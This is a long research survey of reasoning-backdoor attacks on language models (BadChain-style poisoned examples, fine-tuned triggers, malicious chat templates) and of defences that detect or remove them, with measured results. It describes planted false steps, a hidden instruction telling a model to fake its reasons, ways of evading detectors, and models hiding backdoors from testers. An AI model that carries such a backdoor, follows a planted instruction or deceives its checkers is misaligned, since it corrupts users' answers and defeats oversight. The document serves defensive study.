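As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of a poisoned reasoning dataset in general use, or of a publicly available model into which an attacker had trained a reasoning backdoor. Claims of real cases tend to involve something else. For example, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article by the security company AISLE, claims that models with hidden behaviour have "already happened in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, which its makers uploaded to a public site as a demonstration. That model spread false information and did not attack written reasoning.

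However, attackers have uploaded malicious models. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of people affected could be lower, since one person can download a model several times.

The harm in these models came from their files, not from their training. Some contained a Windows program that could give an attacker remote control of a computer. The attackers had also altered the chat template, a small program that formats a conversation into the text the model receives. In one group of models, a phrase in the user's message made the template add a hidden instruction to download and run a script. Like DarkMind's backdoor, this one has a trigger but works through the prompt rather than the weights.

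Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the models, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights. No one seems to have searched on a similar scale for poisoned traces in the popular reasoning datasets, some of which are downloaded tens of thousands of times a month. Microsoft's security researchers evidently take the risk seriously, since *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and models could make coding agents run an attacker's code.

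The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no one has used these attacks, because training on poisoned traces can leave benchmark scores almost unchanged, and the filters tested so far would miss many of the altered records. But attackers may also have had little reason to poison traces, since hiding malware in a model file or changing a model's chat template requires no training.

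## Defences that do not read the reasoning

Older backdoor defences try to remove the trigger or break its link to the planted behaviour, without checking whether the reasoning makes sense. *Critical-CoT* compares four of them on the GSM8K benchmark, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The attack apparently used poisoned worked examples in the prompt, as BadChain does.

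| Defence | Attack success in the trace | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 93.9% |
| Further training on clean data | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| ONION (removes improbable words) | 64.8% | 87.9% |
| Shuffle (reorders steps) | 32.6% | 68.7% |
| Shuffle++ (reorders words) | 2.2% | 31.6% |

The four defences ranked in the same order on CSQA and MATH. But *Critical-CoT* proposes a competing defence, so the researchers who ran the test had an interest in the older methods doing badly. The attack's success rate before any defence is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 81.85% for the undefended GPT-OSS-20B and 86.7% for a different model, Qwen3. If 81.85% is right, ONION lowered the success rate by 17 points instead of 22.

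### Removing improbable words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, start from the idea that a trigger inserted into a sentence makes it less natural. A small language model, GPT-2, calculates the perplexity of the whole input, p₀, and then its perplexity without word i, pᵢ. The word's suspicion score is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION scores each word in an input by how much removing it lowers the text's perplexity. If a film review has a perplexity of 300, removing an ordinary word might lower it to 290, a score of 10, while removing a meaningless string might lower it to 80, a score of 220. ONION deletes every word that scores above a cut-off and passes the rest to the suspect model. The defender needs only the input text, so the method also works with models whose weights are secret.

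Qi and colleagues tested ONION on models that classified film reviews, tweets and news articles. It lowered attack success by 56 percentage points on average and reduced accuracy by about one point. It was much less effective against triggers that were whole sentences. On film reviews, the success rate of attacks on one model fell from 100% to 38% when the triggers were rare words, but only to 76% when the trigger was a sentence. ONION tests words one at a time, and removing a single word from an out-of-place sentence still leaves the rest of it in the text.

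ONION barely affects some newer attacks on text classifiers. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that two attacks on a news classifier still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time after ONION had cleaned the input.

*Critical-CoT* attributes ONION's poor result to triggers made of everyday phrases, whose words are as probable as the text around them. This can't be the full explanation, because the paper's main tests used a string of symbols and an unusual phrase. The unusual phrase may have survived for the same reason that sentence triggers do.

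Guo and colleagues point out that ONION has even less to remove when the trigger is a concept or an internal state. In decomposed reasoning poison, for example, the trigger is the mathematics problem itself, so removing it would delete the question.

Deleting words also does more harm in reasoning tasks than in sentiment classification. A positive film review usually stays positive without one of its words, but removing "half" or "each" from a word problem may change the answer. This probably explains why clean accuracy fell by six points on GSM8K.

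### Further training on clean data

Clean fine-tuning is meant to overwrite a backdoor in the model's weights. A BadChain attack leaves the weights clean and puts the false step in the prompt, so however much the defender retrains the model, it will learn the false step again from the next poisoned prompt.

In the *Critical-CoT* comparison, clean training raised the attack's success rate on all three datasets, by 0.6 to 3.4 points. *Critical-CoT* attributes this to the training data resembling the worked examples in the prompt, which may have made the model better at following them. The increases are small enough that they could also be due to chance.

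The method at least makes sense for a backdoor in the weights, but its results against such backdoors vary widely. In *CleanGen*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested it on five backdoored chat models. It cut one attack's success rate from 77% to 12% and another's from 20% to zero. Two other rates fell only from 35% to 26% and from 45% to 38%, and the fifth rose from 65% to 76%.

Qi and colleagues' results suggest that the differences depend partly on how common the trigger is. After clean fine-tuning, backdoors with rare words as triggers still worked 94% to 100% of the time in nearly every test. Those with very common words as triggers worked 66% of the time on film reviews, compared with 93% without the fine-tuning. Clean reviews contain many common words, so they can teach the model to stop treating such a word as a trigger, but rare triggers never appear in them. However, the effect was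 much smaller on tweets and news.

### Shuffling the examples

Xiang and colleagues, who devised BadChain, also proposed two defences against it. Shuffle randomly reorders the reasoning steps in each worked example, and Shuffle++ also scrambles the words. Both assume that the attack depends more on order than the model's legitimate learning from the examples does.

That assumption fails because sound reasoning also depends on order. In the apple sum, a poisoned example might run 12 × 8 = 96, then 96 − 6 = 90, then 90 × 1.5 = 135. Moving the last step to the front removes the extra multiplication from the end, but the example no longer shows how to solve the problem, because 90 is used before it is calculated. The defender doesn't know which examples the attacker altered, so reordering damages the harmless ones too.

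Shuffle++ almost eliminates the planted step, but the defended model gets fewer than a third of school mathematics problems right and only 20.6% of MATH problems, which makes it of little use.

The comparison omits a simpler defence, which is to delete the examples. Anyone able to shuffle them could do this, and it would remove the poison completely. A reasoning model writes out its steps without being shown how, so it should lose little accuracy on GSM8K. It would lose more where the examples teach something it doesn't know, such as a company's own way of classifying complaints. Neither shuffling nor deleting examples helps when the backdoor is in the weights or in a hidden instruction.

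### Comparing two models

CleanGen checks the suspect model against a second one, the reference model, while the suspect is writing. For each token it calculates

sₜ = P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / P_ref(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where P is the suspect's probability for the token and P_ref is the reference model's. If the suspect finds the token at least 20 times as likely, CleanGen discards it and the reference model supplies another. The defender needs token probabilities from both models, which must divide text into tokens in the same way.

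Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on attacks that made chat models give biased or harmful replies or add unwanted code. The attacks' success rates fell from between 20% and 77% to 3% or less. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in ordinary replies, and generation took about 30% longer.

They did not test it on reasoning backdoors. It should fail against BadChain, because both models would receive the same poisoned examples. If the reference model learns the pattern too, it will also assign the planted step a high probability, and the ratio will stay near 1.

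CleanGen is better suited to catching a false step planted in the weights. A backdoored model might give a probability of 90% to the multiplication sign that begins "× 1.5", while the reference model gives it 0.1%, a ratio of 900. But Li and colleagues' reference model is deliberately less capable than the suspect model. If the suspect gives 90% to a correct but difficult step and the reference gives it 2%, the ratio is 45, and CleanGen replaces good reasoning with worse. This would do the most damage on hard problems, where people most need the stronger model.

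The reference model can have backdoors of its own, as long as it doesn't share the suspect model's backdoor. When Li and colleagues used reference models that other attackers had backdoored, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Finding an independent reference model could be harder for reasoning, because many developers train on the same few public collections of traces. Two models trained on the same poisoned collection could both produce the same false step.

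### Probabilities along the trace

Some newer detectors were built for attacks on reasoning, but they measure how the model produces the trace instead of judging what it says. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, compare the probability of each token with and without the prompt:

sₜ = log P(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − log P(rₜ | r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Here x is the whole prompt and rₜ is the token at position t in the trace. A planted step should score highly because it is likely with the poisoned prompt and unlikely without it. Ordinary steps also get some help from the prompt, since they use its names and numbers, so STAR looks for a run of high scores. It keeps a running total,

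gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

and flags the trace if the total passes a cut-off. Park and colleagues set k at 2 and the cut-off at 8.5. Three tokens in a row with scores of 5, 6 and 4 would bring the total to 3, then 7, then 9, and trigger an alarm. Tokens that score below 2 bring it back towards zero.

The tests of STAR covered two versions of BadChain and an attack through hidden instructions, on four models and five datasets. With the false positive rate held at 5%, STAR caught about 99% or more of the attacks in all 30 tests on the two smaller models, which have 8 billion weights each. Its detection rate on the larger models was mostly high but fell as low as 41%. ONION, tested alongside it, did worse than flagging inputs at random in 37 of the 60 tests, catching fewer than 5% of the attacks.

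STAR's standard cut-off doesn't suit every case. For the instruction attack on Qwen3 8B, it gave an F1 of only 61% to 75%, although STAR's scores separated attacked and clean traces almost perfectly. A defender would therefore need clean traces from each model to set the cut-off properly.

Park and colleagues also tested STAR against attacks altered to evade it. They conclude that STAR holds up, because detection got worse only where the attack became much less effective, but their results don't fully support this. STAR caught more than 90% of the altered attacks in nine of the ten tests on the smaller models, but in none of the eight on the larger ones. On StrategyQA with Qwen3 32B, it caught only 25%, even though the altered attack succeeded slightly more often than the original.

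The researchers expect STAR to work on backdoors in the weights as well, but have not tested this. STAR would probably miss backdoors whose trigger is a step in the model's own reasoning, because the trigger would be present in both halves of the comparison and the planted step would be likely with or without the prompt.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on reasoning backdoors planted by fine-tuning in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*. The models answered multiple-choice questions about images, and the trigger was in the image. A backdoored model began reasoning correctly, then appeared to reconsider and switched to the attacker's answer. Models without a backdoor also reconsider, so a detector can't identify the attack from the wording alone.

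The detector, InertiaGuard, relies on a difference in certainty. When an honest model changes its mind, it is usually unsure what to write next, while a backdoored one makes the switch almost automatically. InertiaGuard stops the trace after each sentence and has the model give its current answer. For any passage between two of these points, i and j, it calculates

BI = H − D(pⱼ ‖ pᵢ)

where H is the total uncertainty (entropy) over the passage's tokens, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the possible answers have changed. Suppose a model goes from 90% for answer B to 95% for answer A. That change comes to about 2.0. If the passage's total uncertainty is 12, BI is 10, which looks like honest reconsideration. If it is only 0.5, BI is −1.5, which is suspicious. To reduce false alarms, InertiaGuard checks only passages that depend on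 the image, which it finds by replacing the image with a black frame.

At a target false positive rate of 5%, InertiaGuard caught 97.2% of successful attacks on the datasets used for the attacks and 89.5% on other datasets. Simpler detectors that measured only uncertainty performed close to chance on two of the four attacks, and one that measured attention to the image performed close to chance on nearly all of them. InertiaGuard still caught 78.4% of attacks under the strongest of Zhang and colleagues' attempts to evade it, which spread the change of answer over several small steps.

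The method might carry over to text, since it still caught 94.1% and 78.9% without the image check. It requires token probabilities, the ability to rerun the model on altered inputs, and 50 clean traces from the same task. It also depends on the answer changing, so it would probably miss over-long reasoning or a false step that does not change the answer.

### Hidden states

A defender who has the model's weights can also inspect its hidden states, the numbers the model computes between reading a token and choosing the next. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses them to separate prompts with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly, but the backdoor only made the model switch from English to French or German. The internal features that revealed the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so finding a backdoor this way may not be enough to switch it off.

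Hidden states would matter more if models stopped reasoning in text. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies backdoors in experimental models that reason in hidden states and leave no written steps to check. It proves that, for one class of these models, any backdoor with a high success rate must leave a detectable pattern in the hidden states. But in a design with an additional processing layer, 98% of the detection signal disappeared.

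### Scanning the weights

Scanners examine a model before anyone uses it. One scanner described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* reverse-engineers a possible trigger and planted output, then inserts the trigger into harmless prompts and counts how often the output appears. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack tries to make the model reproduce memorised poisoned examples and looks for text that recurs in them, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sorts a large pool of prompts into groups and gives each group an anomaly score. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads the weights without running the model.

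| Scanner | Backdoors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the Haystack | Fixed outputs, models of up to 14 billion weights | Found 36 of 41, with no false positives on 13 clean models |
| *Activation-matched Finetuning* | Eight models, including public "sleeper agents" | Trigger group ranked well above chance in all eight |
| Khilar | Ordinary triggers, two small older models | Named a word or word part from the trigger in 14 of 14 |

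None of these tests used a reasoning backdoor. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

A fixed output is easier to find than a false reasoning step because the step's words and numbers change with every question. Insecure code varies in the same way, and Trigger in the Haystack did less well when that was the planted behaviour. It recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models. Khilar's method became less reliable when the attacker trained the model to resist it.

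The anomaly scores look more promising for reasoning backdoors, because one of the triggers combined a topic with a tone by expressing obsession with a particular series of novels. Prompts with only the topic or only the tone also scored as anomalous, which could help a defender who had not guessed the exact condition. But the pool has to include prompts close to the trigger, and a condition such as "the reasoning contains an addition" may not correspond to any one group of prompts.

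All of these scanners need the model's weights, so customers of a hosted model can't use them. The scanners also can't detect BadChain or DarkMind, because these attacks don't change the weights.

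## Training or prompting a model to check its own reasoning

A false step such as "× 1.5" may pass a filter that scores words or probabilities, but anyone who reads the problem can see that the step is unjustified. Several defences therefore have the suspect model check its own reasoning. Some only change the prompt, while others train the model to recognise and reject bad steps.

### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

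*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) treats a backdoor as a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's chosen answer. If a model picks option C whenever the trigger appears, no sound reasoning leads to C, so making the model write out its reasoning should expose a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. The method suits people who use a model through a company's interface, because it needs no access to the weights, no clean data and no knowledge of the trigger.

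The user first gets the model's ordinary answer, then asks again with a worked example that restates a question and assesses every option before choosing one. A person or a model compares the results. In the experiments, GPT-4 did this and flagged an attack if the two answers differed, if the reasoning mentioned a trigger or special rule, or if the reasoning contradicted the original answer.

In the main tests, the model had a hidden instruction to choose answer C whenever the trigger appeared and to invent another reason for its choice if anyone asked. The four test sets were MMLU (a broad exam), CSQA, ARC (school science) and AQuA (algebra).

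| Model | Attacks caught, all four sets | False positive rate, without AQuA | False positive rate, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86–95% | 3–19% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73–85% | 9–28% | 60% |
| Gemini | 72–87% | 6–26% | 77% |
| Llama 3 | 79–87% | 15–28% | 64% |

Without the worked example, telling GPT-4 to think step by step caught only 14% to 38% of the attacks, because the model kept following the attacker's rule.

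The false positives on AQuA come mostly from comparing the two answers. A model often changes its answer to an algebra problem once it reasons, and the method counts any change as a sign of attack. The simpler reasoning prompts had almost the same false positive rate on GPT-4, between 56% and 60%. Li and colleagues suggest ignoring changed answers and checking only whether the reasoning supports the answer, which would catch fewer attacks but raise fewer false alarms. They don't report how many attacks this version would still catch, so it's unclear how much of the method's success comes from checking the reasoning.

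The main objection to this method is that corrupted reasoning can agree with a corrupted answer, as in the apple sum that ends with 90 × 1.5 = 135. Li and colleagues tested the method against BadChain, which plants this kind of step. On GSM8K, the method caught 77% of attacks on GPT-4o and 67% of those on Gemini. On the Letter task, it caught only 52% and 38%, respectively. The false positive rate was at most 1%.

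### Why two later papers score it so differently

*Critical-CoT* reports that with Chain-of-Scrutiny, the planted step still appeared in 63.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's triggered traces on GSM8K, compared with 86.7% without a defence. The results on CSQA and MATH were similar. Guo and colleagues tested an adapted version on the same model and report a Detection F1 of 76.4% for latent attacks, 79.8% for fallacy injections and 81.1% for post-hoc attacks. The two papers measured different things, so the method can look weak in the first and fairly good in the second without the results conflicting.

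The 63.8% is the share of triggered questions on which the model still writes the planted step, so lower is better. Detection F1, where higher is better, measures how well a model classifies finished traces. A detector could have a perfect F1 without preventing any planted steps.

The papers also differ in what the model was asked to check. In a worked example from *Critical-CoT*, GPT-OSS-20B correctly counts a child's 9 toys, multiplies by 5 because of the trigger phrase, and answers 45. When the user asks whether the reasoning contradicts the answer, the model replies that the multiplication rule is arbitrary but that it applied the rule consistently. Guo and colleagues instead had the model label each step as supported or unsupported. By that test, the multiplication in the toy example is unsupported, even though the answer agrees with it.

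The third difference is which model does the checking. In *Critical-CoT*, the model under attack checks its own work with the poisoned examples still in its prompt. In the other test, a clean model, GPT-OSS-20B, read traces already written for the test set, so it was not checking its own reasoning.

*Critical-CoT* may also understate how well the original method works. The toy trace explicitly mentions the trigger, which Li and colleagues' rules would have flagged. The worked example meant to guide the model also contained the attacker's step, whereas Li and colleagues use a clean example.

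The adapted version works much better on a more capable model. On Llama 3.2 3B, its detection F1 was only 28.5% to 40.4%. GPT-OSS-20B scored between 32.2% and 42.2% without the scrutiny procedure, and the adapted version roughly doubled those scores.

### Working around the trigger

Detecting an attack does not give the user a correct answer. *SLIP* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompt meant to recover one from an assistant with a malicious hidden instruction. The prompt tells the assistant to pick out the phrases that matter for the task and score each from 0 to 100 according to the label it suggests. The assistant then drops any score far from the rest and averages what remains.

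Suppose scores below 50 mean a negative film review and higher scores a positive one. Two phrases from a favourable review score 70 and 75, and the trigger scores 0. The average of all three is about 48, which gives the attacker's label, "negative". Without the trigger's outlying score, the average is 72.5, and the label is "positive".

Across GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3, SLIP reduced the average attack success rate, measured on the answer, to 25.13%, so about one attack in four still worked. Clean accuracy was 87.15%. SLIP's averaging makes less sense when the labels have no natural order. If a news article contains one phrase typical of the first of four topics and one typical of the last, their average could point to a middle topic that the article never mentions. SLIP would also need a different design for free-form mathematics, which has no fixed labels to score.

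### Rewarding the model for marking bad steps

In *Thought Purity*, Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) train the model to find the planted step, set it aside and still answer correctly. They start with ordinary questions and sound reasoning traces, using GPT-4o to write traces for datasets that have none. They then add a trigger and a planted step to some records. Each of these records has a warning marker at the start of the trace, two other markers around the planted step, and a correct final answer.

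The model then goes through reinforcement learning with the same group-relative method as DeepSeek-R1. The reward is the sum of two rule-based parts:

R = R(outcome) + R(process)

The outcome part rewards a correct answer in the required format. The process part rewards the model for writing the warning marker when a trigger is present and for enclosing the malicious step.

Xue and colleagues measure recovery with a cure rate and a reject rate:

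Cure rate = (accuracy with defence − accuracy without defence) / (accuracy with no attack − accuracy without defence)

Reject rate = (attack success without defence − attack success with defence) / attack success without defence

Both accuracies in the numerator of the cure rate are for attacked questions. A cure rate of 100% would mean that the defence restored all the accuracy that the attack removed. The reject rate uses the share of answers that match the attacker's goal.

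On GSM8K, for example, the attack reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 85.82% to 21.76%, and Thought Purity raised it to 24.49%. It therefore recovered 2.73 of the 64.06 percentage points lost, a cure rate of about 4%. The table gives the cure rate followed by the reject rate for three 8-billion-parameter models.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1.4% / 40.0% | 2.8% / 2.2% | 3.5% / 23.4% |
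| CSQA | 8.1% / 9.1% | 4.3% / 2.2% | 24.1% / 11.9% |
| GSM8K | 13.2% / 9.2% | 4.3% / 5.4% | 3.3% / 17.2% |
| StrategyQA | 7.6% / 2.3% | 13.7% / 8.1% | 28.9% / 20.4% |

The average cure rate for the two reasoning models is only 7%, although Xue and colleagues describe the reduction in attack success as significant. The 40% reject rate is the exception, but even there the number of correct answers rose by one in 150. The gains are larger on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, but its accuracy on clean GSM8K questions fell from 73% to 68%.

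These results are especially weak because the attack seems to use the same trigger in training and testing. The model also rarely gave what the researchers call a perfect answer, which warns of the attack and leaves out the harmful step. Sometimes it wrote the warning but still followed the attacker's rule.

The process reward seems to help. When Xue and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, accuracy under attack fell below that of the untrained model in seven of the eight tests on reasoning models. For Qwen3 on GSM8K, it fell from 21.76% to 15.09%.

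### How vulnerable are recent open models?

Both training papers also measured BadChain-style attacks on undefended models, and the table compares their results on GSM8K. *Critical-CoT* tested the first three models and Xue and colleagues tested the last three. The two papers used different prompts, and Xue and colleagues appear to count traces in their general success rate.

| Model | Accuracy with no attack | Attack success in the trace | Attack success in the answer |
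|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.9% | 81.85% | 80.8% |
| Llama2-13B | 43.4% | 83.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8% | 62.8% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.0% | 29.4% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 73.0% | 83.8% | 38.0% |

Newer models are still vulnerable, but the table gives little evidence that better reasoning makes them more vulnerable. Llama2 solved fewer than half as many problems as GPT-OSS-20B, yet wrote the planted step about as often. The attack's success rate in Llama2's final answers is also higher than the model's ordinary accuracy, so the answers counted as successes must include some that apply the attacker's rule to a wrong result.

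Xue and colleagues conclude that more intelligent reasoning models are easier to manipulate, because Qwen3-8B did worse under attack than the less accurate DeepSeek model. The models in the last two rows are more closely matched, since both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. DeepSeek trained its version on reasoning traces, while Meta trained the Instruct version to follow instructions. The DeepSeek version wrote the planted step much less often on GSM8K, less often on CSQA and StrategyQA, and about equally often on Letter. Their training also differs in other ways, but comparing them comes closer to testing the effect of reasoning training than comparing models from different families.

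### How Critical-CoT builds its training data

Critical-CoT also trains the model, but with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. The defender needs access to the weights but doesn't need to know the trigger, the planted behaviour or even whether the model has a backdoor.

To prepare for prompt attacks, the researchers take a solved problem, insert a trigger into its question, and add a false step and a wrong answer. They place a second question containing the same trigger after this poisoned example. A clean model, Qwen3, receives the prompt and an instruction to look for steps that the problem doesn't require or that depend on a particular phrase. Its response identifies the false step, names the trigger if possible, and solves the second question properly.

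The researchers then remove the instruction and save each poisoned prompt with its good response. The protected model learns from these pairs to look for an attack without being told to.

A model with a backdoor in its weights receives no poisoned examples during use, so it needs different training data. To create this data, the researchers insert a trigger at a random place in a question, choosing from about 50 that include symbols, unusual phrases and everyday phrases. Qwen3 then writes a response that identifies the trigger, states that it will be ignored and answers the question normally.

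Half of the final dataset consists of clean prompts with ordinary responses, to stop the model from reporting attacks where there are none. About 1,000 examples were enough for nearly the full effect.

### Two stages of training

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which pushes down

L(defensive examples) + λ L(clean examples)

where each L is the usual next-token error and λ sets how much weight the clean examples receive. This teaches the model what a defensive response looks like, but makes it overcautious.

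The second stage uses direct preference optimisation. Each prompt x has a preferred response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. For a poisoned prompt, y⁺ exposes the attack and y⁻ follows it. For a clean prompt, y⁺ is an ordinary answer and y⁻ is a false alarm. Training pushes down the average of

−log σ(β[Δ⁺ − Δ⁻])

with Δ⁺ = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁺ | x) and Δ⁻ defined in the same way for y⁻. Here π is the probability that the model now gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen reference model. Δ⁺ therefore measures how much more likely the good response has become, and Δ⁻ does the same for the bad one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference.

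If the model hasn't changed from the reference, both Δs are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises Δ⁺ to 2 and lowers Δ⁻ to −3, with β set to 0.1, the expression inside σ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Training can reduce the loss by making the good response more likely, the bad one less likely, or both.

The table shows how each stage affected GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K under prompt attacks.

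| Training | Model identifies the false step | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.7% | 93.9% | 0% |
| Supervised only | 92.6% | 87.9% | 76.5% | 13.4% |
| Preference only | 24.3% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 0.3% |
| Both | 98.9% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 1.0% |

Preference training alone restored almost as much accuracy as both stages together, although *Critical-CoT* presents the supervised stage as the foundation of the defence. With preference training alone, the model rarely pointed out the attack, so the supervised stage seems mainly to add explicit warnings. These are useful to an operator who wants to know about an attack, but they may not be what protects the answer.

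The paper also argues that false positives do no harm, because ignoring an irrelevant phrase leaves the answer unchanged. The supervised stage casts doubt on this, since clean accuracy fell by 17 points when the false positive rate was 13.4%. False positives may not account for every error, but a model that dismisses parts of a question too readily could easily dismiss something it needs.

If only one prompt in 1,000 contained an attack, even a 1% false positive rate would make about nine in ten warnings false alarms.

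### Results against both kinds of attack

After both stages, the planted step appeared in fewer than 1% of triggered traces for every model and dataset. These are the GSM8K results:

| Model | Attack | Success in the trace, no defence | Success in the trace, defended | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Accuracy under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompt | 81.85% | 0.42% | 9.7% | 92.2% |
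| GPT-OSS-20B | Fine-tuning | 97.91% | 0.61% | 2.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Prompt | 86.7% | 0.51% | 7.8% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuning | 98.94% | 0.59% | 1.1% | 91.7% |
| Llama2-13B | Prompt | 83.7% | 0.58% | 8.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama2-13B | Fine-tuning | 83.84% | 0.32% | 5.1% | 38.2% |

These results are much better than Thought Purity's, although the models and prompts differ. The models also lost little of their ordinary ability, with clean accuracy falling by about 1 to 2 points in the prompt setting.

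GPT-OSS-20B recovered only to 72.4% after the fine-tuning attack because the attack had damaged the model. With the backdoor and no defence, it answered 74.4% of clean questions correctly, down from 93.9% originally, so the defence restored nearly all of its remaining ability. But the backdoor was crude, since anyone who knew the original score would notice a drop of almost 20 points. Defences should also be tested against backdoors that leave clean accuracy intact. The one in Qwen3 is a better test because the model still scored 89.6%.

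The defence also transfers between tasks. Models trained to resist attacks on arithmetic identified 92.6% to 96.6% of planted steps in common-sense questions, and those trained on common sense identified 89.9% to 95.6% in arithmetic. The planted steps differ between the tasks, as the arithmetic ones multiply a number and the common-sense ones move the answer along by one letter. But in every attack the paper shows in full, the planted step comes at the end and mentions the trigger, so a model could learn to look for that pattern without learning to check reasoning. The tests don't include subtler mistakes, such as adding 125 stamps where the problem requires subtracting them.

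### Did the model already know the triggers?

*Critical-CoT* reports its main results on two test triggers that it describes as unseen, a string of symbols and an unusual phrase. But it also gives both as examples of triggers in the training set. The appendix doesn't resolve the contradiction because it has no full list of training triggers.

The appendix also reports a test of an everyday phrase, in which the planted step again appears less than 1% of the time. But another passage includes that phrase among those the defence teaches the model to treat as conversational filler, so the model may have trained on all three.

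Overlap between the defender's training data and the attacker's trigger matters most for backdoors in the weights. Training on clean data usually fails to remove these backdoors because the trigger never appears in that data. If the defender's data happen to include the trigger followed by correct reasoning, training directly breaks the link between the trigger and the faulty reasoning. That would be a good result for a defender who guessed the trigger, but little evidence that the defence works for one who didn't. In a prompt attack, the model can find the false step in the poisoned example even if the trigger is new, so those results depend less on the overlap.

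The Critical-CoT researchers did not investigate triggers based on topic, intent or context. They say existing reasoning attacks mostly use explicit triggers, but call extending the defence to implicit ones an important direction for research. DarkMind and decomposed reasoning poison already use implicit triggers. Critical-CoT teaches the model to notice and ignore a phrase that doesn't belong. If the trigger is the mathematics problem itself or an addition step in the model's own trace, nothing looks out of place, and the model can't solve the problem while ignoring the trigger.

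### Can a compromised model police itself?

Guo and colleagues object that a model asked to check its own reasoning may already be compromised. How serious this problem is depends on where the backdoor is.

A prompt attack corrupts the model's instructions but not its weights, so the model can still recognise a bad step. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 exposed most of the simple attacks even though the hidden instruction told it to conceal the rule. But the attacker and defender both give instructions to the same model, so the attacker may be able to add one that overrides the check. *Critical-CoT* gives this as a reason for training the model instead of relying on a defensive prompt.

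The objection is stronger when the attacker has changed the model's weights, a kind of attack that Li and colleagues did not test. A prompt-only version of Critical-CoT failed against one such attack, and Qwen3 multiplied a correct answer of 9 by 2.1 despite the warning. The prompt also caused false alarms, such as when Llama2 treated a mention of Christmas in a word problem as a trigger.

An attacker can make the corrupted step look like self-checking. Zhang and colleagues describe such attacks on image-reasoning models, including one in which the model inserts a statement that explains away the correct answer. A user who sees the model reconsider its work might trust the result more.

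Critical-CoT succeeded against fine-tuned backdoors, so the objection isn't decisive. Further training changes the weights, so the model checking its reasoning is not quite the one the attacker supplied. However, those attackers did not prepare for the defence. A harder test would use an attacker who knows how Critical-CoT works and trains the model to keep the backdoor while producing convincing warnings about other triggers. In *Sleeper Agents*, safety training taught a model to hide its backdoor from testers, which is a reason to run this harder test before relying on the method.

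A compromised model might still provide useful information about its own backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) aims to make poisoned models aware of their backdoors. It also includes a prompt for a separate inspector that checks users' messages for candidate triggers or anything similar in meaning. A defender can test a candidate trigger by comparing the model's behaviour with and without it, and so doesn't have to rely on the model's report.

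A different model can also check the training data before training starts. *GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach against SABER, the attack that poisons a small helper model for programming. DeepSeek-R1 examines each training record for faulty logic and suspicious patterns. GPT-3.5 then rewrites the flagged plans, using three similar records that passed inspection as examples.

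With 6% of the data poisoned, GUARD reduced SABER's success rate in the helper's reasoning from 80.95% to 19.05% on one test set and from 72.73% to 36.36% on the other. These percentages match drops from 17 to 4 of 21 cases and from 16 to 8 of 22, so the estimates are rough. A false alarm does less harm when GUARD rewrites the record instead of deleting it, because the developer still has a usable plan. But a poisoned record that passes inspection could become one of the examples for GPT-3.5 and spread its error to the repaired data. GUARD also requires access to the training data, so it can't help someone who has only the finished model.

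## A separate model that checks every step

A backdoored model's report on its own reasoning may be part of the attack. An independent verifier avoids this problem as long as the attacker cannot access its weights or instructions. Researchers first trained step-by-step verifiers to make other models better at mathematics.

### Scoring steps to improve solutions

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, was the first thorough comparison of the two, using the GSM8K school maths problems. Annotators read a model's solution beside a correct one and marked the first major mistake. The researchers labelled every step before the mistake correct, and the mistake and every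 step after it incorrect. They used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates after each step whether the reasoning so far is correct.

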